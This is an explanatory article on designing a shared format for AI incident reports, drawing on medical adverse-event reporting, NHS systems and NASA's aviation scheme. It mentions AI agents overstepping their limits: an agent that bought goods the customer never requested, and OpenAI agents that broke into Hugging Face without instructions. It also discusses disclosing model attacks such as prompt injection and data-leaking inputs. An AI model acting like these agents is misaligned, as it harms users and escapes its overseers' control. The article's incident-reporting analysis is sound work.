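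The article proposes adding fields for security incidents but warns against requiring them for other incidents. In one of its examples, which involved no attacker, a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and British officials fined an unrelated driver. A form that required "attack method" and "attacker's skill" would invite nonsense answers, and whoever filled it in might spend less time on important questions, such as who was fined and whether anyone cancelled the fine. The article makes the same point about incidents involving human rights and robots, where requiring detailed attack documentation could obscure the harm.

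An existing cybersecurity form would not fill the gap either. Those forms usually describe a bug in a particular program, which its maker can fix. Bieringer and colleagues argue that many attacks on AI work against almost any model and often have no reliable fix, so it is more useful to record which weaknesses attackers actually use. An attack's danger also depends on the system's purpose. Making a vision system confuse red with green is far more dangerous in a car than at a supermarket checkout, where it only has to recognise apples.

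Conditional fields seem to meet both concerns if the condition is right. Asking whether any person *or system* got past a protection would work better than asking whether there was an attacker. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents broke in without instructions, so both companies could truthfully answer that no person had attacked them, and the weaknesses that the agents used would go unrecorded. The answer may not be known at first, so the form needs an "unknown" option, and someone has to follow it up. *When it comes to AI incidents* similarly calls for a clear path for a safety incident to become a security incident.

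In FHIR, an extension can check other fields only when it is present, so it can't require its own presence. HL7 therefore puts such requirements in a profile. The AI format could do the same, with a profile containing the rule "if a protection was bypassed, include the security extension". Software would reject a record that broke this rule.

### An illustrative core

The following core is an illustration, and no standards body has proposed it. The customer and the shop fill in its thirteen fields for the filter purchase.

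| Field | Customer, 6 March | Shop, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | C-1 | S-1 |
| Event identifier | Order 58213 | Order 58213; developer's session 7740 |
| Status of the record | First report | Final |
| Reporter's role | User | Operator |
| When it happened | 3 March, evening, Toronto time | 4 March, 02:15 UTC |
| Country | Canada | Canada |
| System | "The shop's chatbot" | Shopping assistant 3.2 |
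| Organisation running it | The shop | The shop |
| What happened | "I asked for two filters and it bought twelve" | Agent ordered two packs of six that the search tool listed as single filters |
| Did harm occur? | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Financial loss | Financial loss |
| In use or being tested? | In use | In use |
| Did anyone or anything bypass a protection? | Unknown | No |

The customer can answer every question without technical knowledge, and software can fill in the record identifier and the status. The order number shows that the two records describe one purchase, and the session number helps locate the developer's record. A program can reconcile the dates because each has a time zone.

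These fields are enough for counting incidents and removing duplicates, but not for another shop to check its own agent. The agent extension is meant to supply the information needed for that check. Its fields come mostly from the functional description of an agent. Only the shop completes the extension, with help from the developer.

| Field in the agent extension | Shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | The trace number for the session |
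| Model | Exact version and active safeguards, from the developer |
| Scaffold | The shop's own, version 3.2 |
| Tools called | Product search, then payment |
| Intended access | Read the catalogue; pay for what the customer requested |
| Actual access | Read the catalogue; pay for any item without approval |
| Who directed the action | No one |
| Limit crossed | Unwritten: buy only what the customer asked for |
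| Activity logs | Developer holds the model's inputs and outputs until 3 April; payment company holds the charge |

A profile for operators could require this extension whenever the system can call tools. A record of the Hugging Face breach would need both the agent and the security extensions. A record of the benefits system that wrongly accused families of fraud would need neither, and its operator could enter a period of several years under "when it happened". A regulator's profile could add the dates of detection and notification, which the core leaves out.

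The choice of thirteen core fields is debatable. For instance, the core omits the number of people affected because a single customer can't know it, but a health ministry might want it in every record. The ministry could require it in a profile without making the customer guess.

### "Unknown" and "not applicable"

A required field should accept either a value or a reason the value is missing. FHIR lets a sender leave out most required values and give a reason, such as "unknown". HL7 forbids the sender to invent a value just to satisfy the rule. A later version of the rules adds that if a required list of codes includes "unknown", the sender must use that code, so that a search finds all the unknown cases in one place.

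For an AI incident, the field for an agent's spending limit could have several entries that people easily confuse.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $500 | The agent could spend up to $500 |
| No limit | The agent could spend any amount |
| Not applicable | The agent had no way to pay |
| Unknown | The reporter doesn't know whether there was a limit |
| Not asked | The reporter used an older form without this field |

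Whether a blank field means "not applicable" or "unknown" can change the result of an analysis. Suppose 100 records have a field for whether the agent's payments needed approval. In 40 the answer is "no", in 10 it is "yes", and 50 are blank. If the blanks mean "not applicable", 40 of the 50 agents that could pay, or 80%, did not need approval. If all 100 agents could pay and the blanks mean "unknown", the share could be from 40% to 90%.

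### Changing the format without losing old records

Health organisations move slowly from one version of FHIR to the next. The US rules for using FHIR skip from Release 4 to Release 6 and will not support Release 6 until 2028 at the earliest, so Release 4 will probably remain the main version in the US through 2030, according to MITRE's *FHIR Versions*. HL7 rates the maturity of each part of the standard, and changes that break existing software typically occur only in the less mature parts. HL7 is now putting all of Release 6 to a vote as a stable standard. Any substantive change after that will need another ballot, according to HL7's *FHIR CI-Build*.

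Agents change much faster than that, which is a good reason to give the core and the extensions separate version numbers. The core could stay the same for ten years while engineers revised the agent extension every year. The following rules would keep old records usable:

- Every record states the version of the core and of each extension it uses.
- A minor version may add optional fields or new codes.
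- A major version is necessary to remove a field, make an optional field required or change a field's meaning.
- No one reuses the name of a retired field for something else.
- If most reporters use a field from an extension, the next major version may move it into the core, with a published mapping from the old field.

A specification can be inconsistent even about the version number. The text of ETSI's registry specification sets the first version to 1.0.0, but its annex sets it to 1.0.1. Two programmers could both follow the document and produce entries with different version numbers, and a program that accepted only one of those numbers would reject entries with the other.

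### Testing whether a system conforms

A company's claim that its software "supports" a format means little if most of the fields are optional. The company should name the profile and version its software supports, and say whether the software sends records, receives them or both. This is a good idea from HL7 version 3, and it doesn't require anything like that standard's Reference Information Model.

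The easiest test is to run a sample file through a validator, which can find a missing field, an invalid code or a broken condition, but can't check whether "3 March" is the date of the purchase or the refund. *Building a Standardized Cancer Synoptic Report With Semantic and Syntactic Interoperability*, which combines FHIR with SNOMED CT, says that such a system can achieve its purpose only once people have fully tested it in real settings.

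For AI incidents, testers could give several companies the same case files, perhaps the filter purchase, a prompt injection and the biased benefits system, and have each company produce records from them. They would then compare the records field by field and measure how often the codes agree. They could also import a record into a company's software and export it again to check whether the software keeps an extension it doesn't support, and enter a record of a practice drill to check whether the software counts it as an incident.

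At least one case file should leave out something the form requires, such as the model's version, so that the correct entry is "unknown". If a company's software rejects that entry, its staff will have to make up a version to submit the record. The testers should then fail the software, even though the finished file is valid.

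## What standard adverse-event reports achieved in medicine

Software can pass all of these tests and still produce a database that nobody learns from. Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a common format leads to learning, because companies and hospitals have filed standard reports of *adverse events* for decades. An adverse event is any harm to a patient who has taken a drug or used a device, whether or not the product caused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse-event reporting a critical first step for AI regulation and cites the American systems for drugs and vaccines as examples.

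### Four items that make a report valid

Drug companies and regulators exchange reports of side effects in a format called E2B. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. A full report can have well over a hundred data elements, but a valid one needs only four items, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulatory affairs:

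- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspect drug
- an adverse event

A patient counts as "identifiable" without a name if the report gives their initials, age or sex. For the reporter, initials, an address or qualifications are enough. A nurse who writes that a woman fainted after taking a particular tablet has supplied all four items. The time limit for reporting a serious case starts once the company has them, so the company can't wait to report until it understands the cause.

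An AI incident also has a reporter and an event. The suspect drug corresponds to the AI system, although a product name may not identify what ran. An E2B report can list several drugs and state whether the reporter suspects each one or the patient merely took it at the same time. A record of the water-filter purchase could likewise list the search tool as suspect and the payment tool as present but not suspected.

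Drug databases use one report per patient as the unit for counting, and the patient's age and sex help identify reports that describe the same case. AI incidents have no clear counterpart to the patient, because some have thousands of victims and many control incidents have none.

An AI format could require an identifiable *event* instead, using the event identifier from the illustrative core.

### Follow-up reports and duplicates

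Under E2B, the first organisation to send a case electronically gives it a worldwide identifier, and anyone who passes the case on must keep it. When the sender learns more, it sends a new version with the same identifier and a later date for the most recent information. It can also mark a version as an amendment, which corrects an earlier one, or as a nullification, which cancels the case. Under these rules, the shop's first report on the filters ("cause unknown") and its final one ("search tool listed packs of six as single filters") would count as one case.

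The identifier doesn't help when two people report the same case separately. A patient may tell both her doctor and the manufacturer, and each may start a new case. The regulator then has to look for duplicates by comparing ages, sexes, drugs and dates. It could mistake two 70-year-old women who took the same common drug and fainted on the same day for one patient, or miss a duplicate because someone mistyped a birth date.

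Researchers who use MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of medical-device reports, often find duplicates and correct miscoded entries by hand. For *Adverse events associated with full-thickness resection devices in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, two researchers looked for suspected duplicates and a third checked their decisions. The team also used the descriptions in wrongly coded entries to recode them. Order and session numbers should make it easier to match reports of the same AI incident.

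E2B lets countries add their own data elements and terminology, as *FDA's Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)* explains. ICH's *E2B(R3) Q&As* (2025) tells senders to leave out an optional element, such as the patient's age, if they have nothing to put in it. This avoids some software errors, but the receiver can't tell whether the sender asked for the age.

Changing the format has taken a long time. ICH published the guide to the current version, R3, in July 2013, according to *Updated ICH E2B(R3) Q&As on ICRs*. Chen (2026) writes in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* that the FDA set 30 September 2026 as the last day it would accept the previous version for drugs already on the market. That is thirteen years after the guide was published, and a description of AI agents from 2013 would be useless today.

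### What shared codes allow

Drug reports describe the event in MedDRA codes. For devices, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a separate set of codes. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reported that all IMDRF members except China and Russia had fully implemented them. The FDA's electronic reporting system also accepts them, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA's eMDR System*.

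An IMDRF guide (2026) includes a worked example in which AI software that checks chest X-rays missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. The training data had included too few elderly patients with other illnesses.

| What the code describes | Code chosen |
|---|---|
| Problem with the device | False negative result |
| Component | Computer software |
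| Type of investigation | Review of event logs; analysis of information from the user |
| Finding | AI training or validation problem |
| Conclusion | Cause traced to AI training or validation process |
| Patient's condition | Pneumonia |
| Effect on health | Misdiagnosis, delay to diagnosis and three others |

An AI incident format could copy these separate codes, which let a manufacturer add the cause later and show what the conclusion rests on.

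However, the codes in the example don't show that the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. An analyst could find every AI training problem in the database but not every problem that began with an update. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received new software versions. The version could go in a separate field or in the device identifier.

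IMDRF revises the codes once a year. In the latest round, the group accepted 128 of 380 change requests, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). The release notes list no new codes for device problems, although the group reworded 43 existing ones. The release also included a mapping from the broader device-problem codes to MedDRA.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. Shared codes let them combine the MAUDE reports on these devices with safety notices from 18 European countries. A published mapping converted the FDA's codes into IMDRF codes, and two researchers coded the European notices. Agreement between the two researchers was far higher (kappa 0.80) than between two reviewers who rated the severity of AI incidents (0.31). This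 is probably because the researchers only had to choose among 27 broad categories of problem.

Of the 903 devices, 36 appeared only in the American reports (MAUDE), 25 only in the European notices and 16 in both. Someone who read only the American reports would have missed about a third of the devices with a known problem.

The common codes also let the researchers compare problems with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a "usage" problem, meaning that people had not used the software as its maker expected, compared with only 31 of the other 872. The study apparently counted reports that arrived after a recall as well as before it, so this doesn't prove that such reports predict recalls. 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice in either source, though the researchers searched by manufacturer and device name and may have missed records that used a different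 name.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Once reports share codes, an analyst can search them for unusual patterns. Drug regulators often use the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares how large a share of the reports about one product mention a certain event with the share among reports about all other products:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose a database of AI incidents has 200 reports that name a particular checkout tool, and 20 of them mention unauthorised purchases. Another 5,000 reports are about other tools, and 50 of those mention unauthorised purchases.

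| | Unauthorised purchase | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This tool** | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| **All other tools** | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

The share is 10% (20/200) for this tool and 1% (50/5,000) for the others, so the ratio is 10. This tool would easily meet a common rule of thumb, under which a ratio of at least 2 deserves attention if there are three or more reports and chance is an unlikely explanation.

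Even with a ratio of ten, the tool could be the least likely to buy something without permission, because the ratio doesn't account for how many purchases customers make through each tool. Suppose customers made 20 million purchases through this tool and 10 million through all the others. The database would then have one report of an unauthorised purchase per million purchases for this tool and five per million for the rest.

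Even without usage figures, an analyst who looked more closely at the reports could get a very different ratio.

| What the analyst finds | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the counts | 20/200 ÷ 50/5,000 | 10 |
| The 20 reports describe only 4 purchases, with five reports on each | 4/184 ÷ 50/5,000 | 2.2 |
| 4,000 of the other reports concern tools that can't buy anything | 20/200 ÷ 50/1,000 | 2 |
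| A news story has led to 1,800 more complaints that this tool is slow | 20/2,000 ÷ 50/5,000 | 1 |

After the news story, the checkout tool would look entirely ordinary, though it had made just as many unauthorised purchases. An event identifier would help the analyst find duplicates, and a field for what each system could spend would let the analyst leave out tools that can't buy anything. No field could correct for the news story's effect, because the story changed who decided to report.

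A signal is still valuable if someone follows it up. By July 1999, the American vaccine database had received 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction after a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials advised doctors to suspend its use. Researchers used data from outside the database to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants and confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Investigators could follow up reports about the checkout tool by using the developer's activity logs to count its purchases and check how many had a customer's approval.

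Regulators still work this way. The FDA publishes a list of possible risks it has found in drug reports, titled *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

### Missing reports and missing usage data

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with a fuller count of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

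This variation makes it hard to correct for the missing reports. At the median rate of underreporting, 60 reports would represent 1,000 reactions. They would represent about 330 if 82% of reactions went unreported, and 3,000 if 98% did. Researchers therefore tend to treat the counts as minimums, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) does with deaths, injuries and malfunctions in MAUDE.

The number of times people use a product is usually missing as well. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analysed 8,617 MAUDE reports about devices that remove blood clots. MAUDE doesn't give the number of procedures, so the researchers could calculate only events per year of reporting. They also caution that some manufacturers report more readily than others. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* warns that its percentages describe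 the mix of reported events and can't show which heart catheter is riskier.

A surgical navigation system called TruDi shows how this affects AI. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and it has received more since. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. Judging whether the AI made surgery more dangerous would require at least the number of operations before and after the change. Even that might not be enough, because publicity about AI could make surgeons more likely to report problems.

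### Patient-safety reporting in the US and England

Hospitals also report incidents that involve no faulty product, such as falls or patient mix-ups. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has published *Common Formats* for these incidents since 2008. A hospital can send its reports to a patient safety organisation under legal protection. The organisation analyses them and may pass anonymised data to a national network of databases.

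The results were mixed. Congress authorised the network in 2005, but AHRQ didn't publish its first national data until 2019. That year, the health department's inspector general reported in *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges* that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But the inspector general also recommended that AHRQ accept formats other than the Common Formats, so that more of the organisations would contribute national data. Hospitals had evidently learned from local analysis of their reports before national comparisons were available.

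England's national database, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), opened in October 2003 and collected about 30 million records, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), started in July 2021, and the NRLS closed on 30 June 2024.

The new format fixed several problems that also affect AI incident records. It distinguishes the organisation that records an incident from the one where it happened. A record can include several patients, each with a different level of harm, or none. Psychological harm is graded separately from physical harm. Staff can send records immediately instead of in batches, and NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* shows that the typical delay between an incident and its record fell from 18–32 days to zero.

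The same report compares monthly averages from the last period when the old system was dominant (January 2021 to September 2023) with those from the new system (July to December 2024).

| Physical harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
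| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Recorded fatal incidents more than doubled, but NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm increased this much. Under the old system, someone checked the level of harm before the data became available. Staff may also have been unfamiliar with the new form, or given less priority to recording harmless incidents. The mix of organisations that send records has changed, and the definitions differ slightly because the new system clarified the boundaries between levels of harm. NHS England can't say how much each of these contributed.

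Some basic fields also became less complete. The old system had 2,109 incidents without an organisation code, while the new one had 86,017 with no code for either the recording organisation or the place of the incident. The number without an exact date of occurrence rose from 114 to 29,862, although most of these had an estimated date. The number of patients was unknown for another 241,061 incidents in the new system. NHS England suspects that these involved no patients, which an explicit "none" entry would have confirmed.

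Most organisations apparently kept using the old system for a while after joining the new one. Nothing links the two sets of records, so analysts can't easily tell which incidents are in both. An AI incident database that changes its format could avoid this by keeping the old record's identifier in the new record.

NHS England's report evaluates the quality of the data but not whether hospitals prevented more harm after they switched, which would be the real test of whether the new format improved learning.

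### AI devices in the FDA's database

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, is the closest thing to a large database of AI incidents with a standard format. American law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. Manufacturers sent more than 4.4 million initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022, 71% of them within the 30-day deadline, according to an analysis cited in *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*.

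Reports about AI are difficult to find. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) point out in *FDA AI Search* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but its databases contain little information about them beyond summaries in unsearchable PDF files. Researchers have to match lists of AI products against reports, and their totals differ.

| Source | AI devices examined | Reports found |
|---|---|---|
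| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 489, about 36 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Reports about 52 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401 |

The second study is *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The Reuters count covers 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. The other reports could also involve the AI, because a doctor who sees a wrong result may not know where it came from.

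*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these studies, examined reports from 2010 to 2023. It found that reports about AI devices lacked basic information more often than reports about devices in general.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
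| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% or 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(Babic and colleagues give 73% for health professionals, but their own counts, 610 of 943 reports, work out at 65%.)

The format had a field for the location, but none of the 943 reports had a usable entry in it. Sometimes manufacturers had tried to find out more, but the user refused to help or never replied. However, AI may not be the reason these reports differ from those for other devices. Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%), so their manufacturers' habits could explain much of the missing information.

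Reporters had also used the event-type field in misleading ways. Its main values are "malfunction", "injury" and "death". Both reported deaths involved people who had used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the monitor had nothing to do with either. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that its analyst, rather than the software, had made the mistake. Many reported malfunctions of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using an expired test strip.

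The field therefore mixes what happened to the patient with what the device did, which separate codes for harm and cause would avoid.

The number of reports was a poor measure of danger. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, many about user errors. A system that sends patients' heart-rate alarms to hospital staff had only two, but in both cases the emergency alert did not reach the right people.

Babic and colleagues think some faults can't appear in individual reports. If software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, and no single doctor would see the pattern. Doctors may also ignore a triage tool that gives useless advice, and nobody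 would file a report.

They suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA a quarterly report on the device's performance and any changes to its training data or where hospitals use it. These reports could show gradual deterioration that individual records don't show. If the developer of a shopping agent included the number of purchases in similar reports, they would also supply the missing usage data.

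The FDA has since replaced the database with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it launched on 11 March 2026. According to the FDA, AEMS is designed to combine seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year. Chen writes that the device reports had moved to AEMS by the end of May and that new ones appear within about a day.

The change mainly affects access. Companies have the same duty to report as before, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), although in May the FDA announced that it would stop supporting some country codes and adverse-event codes. Before opening the database, users must accept a notice that its data can't be used to establish how often an event happens or to compare rates between products. Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system* notes that the reports are also unverified.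 A hospital choosing between two AI scanners can now find the latest reports about both within a day, but the database still doesn't show how many scans either one has performed.

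## Fields that reporters are reluctant to share

The makers of those two scanners could probably find out how many scans their products have performed, but they may be reluctant to share the number because competitors would want it too. Many fields that make an incident record useful are similarly sensitive, and the record of the water-filter purchase could contain at least four of them.

| Entry | Use to an investigator | Reason to withhold it |
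|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages, in the activity log | Show whether the agent misread "two" | They include her address |
| The shop's system prompt | Shows whether the line about bulk discounts encouraged the purchase | Competitors could copy it |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | Let other shops test their agents | A dishonest seller could use them to make agents over-order |
| Date of the first complaint, and what the engineers did about it | Separates late detection from a decision to wait | A customer's lawyer could use it to prove negligence |

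Hoefer notes that a candid report can give a plaintiff or prosecutor evidence of what a company knew and when. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents through discovery. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that discovery deters companies from writing down the harm their products cause. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared pool of incidents, but after eight years few have done so.

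A company also takes a risk when it writes about someone else's product. If the shop reports that a search tool listed packs of six as single filters, the tool's maker might sue. CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025), on risks in technology supply chains, concludes that limiting companies' legal liability would be the most effective way to get them to share information about a third company. Without that protection, the shop might write only "third-party component", which wouldn't help other shops that use the tool.

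Companies have shared information about cyberattacks for years, but INSA, a US intelligence and security association, reports that they generally leave out intellectual property, personal data, their own identity and their financial losses. The remaining information may be enough to recognise the next attack, but similar records of AI incidents would not be enough to measure the harm AI causes.

### Access levels and sharing labels

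One answer is to show different readers different fields of the same record. NIST, NSA and CISA already treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate practices. Anthropic did something similar with the visa applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts that the company told the State Department about them on a Thursday and on the Friday published a report that did not name the affected systems. A State Department official supplied the details to the press.

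With access levels, an outside researcher can still count incidents and compare the public fields, but she can't test how a public field relates to a hidden one. For example, she might be unable to test whether agents that make payments without approval cause larger losses. A regulator could run that comparison and publish the totals, as long as no total is small enough to identify a company.

Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark what recipients may pass on. They usually label a whole message, but a format could give each field its own label.

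| Label | Who may see it | Possible use in the filter record |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Name of the employee who edited the system prompt |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Date of the first complaint |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Steps to reproduce the fault |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | Model version and scaffold |
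| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Kind of harm |

The researcher sees only the CLEAR fields, though the public record could list the others and their labels. The protocol relies on trust, because nothing in the file stops a recipient from forwarding it. The protocol also limits who may see a field but does not restrict what they may do with it, so a regulator that received the date of the first complaint could still open an investigation. At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned against information-sharing designs that accidentally trigger a duty to report to an authority.

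### Delay, de-identification and pointers

A format could attach a release date to any field that would help an attacker. Researchers would eventually see everything, but they could misread recent trends if whole records were delayed. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month and companies hold back 40 of the records for six months. In December, researchers would find 100 incidents for each month up to June and 60 for each month since, although the actual number had not fallen. Companies could avoid this by publishing the month and the kind of harm immediately and delaying only the rest.

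De-identification removes details that point to a person or company. Deleting a customer's name is not enough if her messages mention her street. NASA's public database of aviation incidents keeps the type of aircraft but replaces the airline's name with "air carrier". Similarly, keeping the name of the AI model but removing the name of the company that used it would work well for a shop, because thousands of shops may use the same model. It would not hide a developer that reports on its own unreleased model, and people who follow the news would recognise the Hugging Face breach from a one-sentence description.

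A researcher can learn what happened, and often why, from de-identified records, but can't tell whether ten similar records come from ten companies or from one. Using the same random code in all of a company's records would solve this, but it would also make the company easier to identify.

The reporter can also keep the most sensitive evidence and record only where it is. For the filters, the public record could state that the developer holds the log of session 7740 until 3 April. The researcher would learn that evidence exists and whom to ask, but not what it contains. If the record included a hash of the log, she could later check that nobody had altered it. This works only if the developer keeps the log. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

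### Why software disclosure rules fit AI badly

In software security, someone who finds a weakness normally tells the maker, who has an agreed time to fix it before the details become public. The CVE programme, begun in 1999, catalogues these weaknesses. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue that several of the assumptions behind this practice do not hold for AI.

| Assumption in software | Problem with AI | Proposal |
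|---|---|---|
| Other people can inspect the faulty code | The model and its data are often secret | Show the same fault on a public model |
| The maker can fix the fault before publication | There may be no reliable fix | Release harmful inputs in batches |
| Incidents are rare enough for engineers, lawyers and press officers to discuss each one | An attack can be a single query, with countless variants | Simple, machine-readable reports |
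| Investigators can trace the fault to a piece of code | It may come from training data or a reused model, and proof may be impossible | Exact versions and a bill of materials |

The first proposal would let a company report a fault without revealing trade secrets. Suppose a certain string of text makes a company's model repeat private training data. The company could describe the cause and reproduce the fault on a public model with unrelated data. Other developers could then test their own models without seeing the company's. This works only if the company has found the real cause, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that finding it may be hard or impossible. It also relies on the same attack succeeding on many models, so publishing the demonstration could endanger all of them.

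The batches, which the paper calls "disclosure datasets", would give developers time to restrict access or add other protections. Researchers could study the inputs that attackers actually use, though they might not learn who was harmed. But developers who had not seen a batch would be unprepared until its release, and attackers would then have a ready-made collection of attack inputs. *Mind the Gap* is a position paper and doesn't test either proposal.

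It also calls for an independent repository that would receive the full reports, confirm that the public model reproduces the fault, and keep the company's name secret. The repository could publish sensitive data only as totals and give approved researchers more access. Bieringer and colleagues would rather not rely on a national government, and they cite the US funding crisis that threatened the CVE programme in April 2025.

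### The Patient Safety Act

Labels and access levels don't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its documents. In 2005 the US Congress tried to solve this problem for hospitals. Find-A-Code's *The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* describes hospitals' fear that lawyers would obtain their internal discussions. Because of this fear, hospitals reported too few events for anyone to analyse.

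The Act protects "patient safety work product". HHS's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality* explains that this includes information people collect or create while reporting and analysing an event. Courts generally can't order a hospital to disclose it. Mitchell Williams' *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations* lists root cause analyses among the protected documents. A hospital can gain the protection by assembling the information for a patient safety organisation and sending it there. The patient's original medical record is not protected, so she and her lawyer can still read it.

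Most general hospitals take part, but outsiders see much less of the data. AHRQ describes an annual quality report based on the combined data. Researchers can use it to learn about common errors, but not about a particular hospital.

A patient injured by a mistake may therefore never find out that the hospital had already analysed the same mistake five times. Patients have challenged this secrecy in court. Florida's constitution gives them a right to see records of adverse incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold reports that state law required it to keep. An AI incident format could prepare for such disputes by putting facts that a law requires, such as the date and the harm, in separate fields from the company's voluntary analysis. A legislature could then protect the analysis without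 hiding the facts.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no system for warning other airlines. AOPA, an American pilots' association, adds that United had reported the event, but the FAA, the aviation regulator, said it didn't know what to do with the information.

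The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 as a voluntary scheme, which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. The FAA grants what it calls "limited immunity". A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can avoid a penalty by sending NASA a written report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. According to NASA (2016), accidents go to the FAA and the national accident investigators instead.

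Reports rose from about 400 a month when the program began to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. There is also more flying now, and the figures don't show what share of incidents people report. AOPA calls it a myth that most people report for the immunity, because about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules, but immunity could have been a motive in the other 58%. Trust probably matters too, and NASA states that nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

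Outsiders can learn far more from ASRS than from the hospital scheme. Researchers and journalists can read individual de-identified reports, and users search the database up to 36,000 times a year, according to NASA. AOPA also credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

ASRS reporters are usually individuals, whereas most AI reporting rules apply to companies. An AI version might work better if engineers could report directly. It could also exclude accidents, as ASRS does, by protecting only reports of near misses and leaving harmful incidents to the ordinary rules. People who were harmed would then lose less information, but companies would have a reason to describe a harmful incident as a near miss.

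The US has no such scheme for AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House told AI companies they must disclose incidents involving their models, but Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties. In November the White House's task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, but it adopted nothing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

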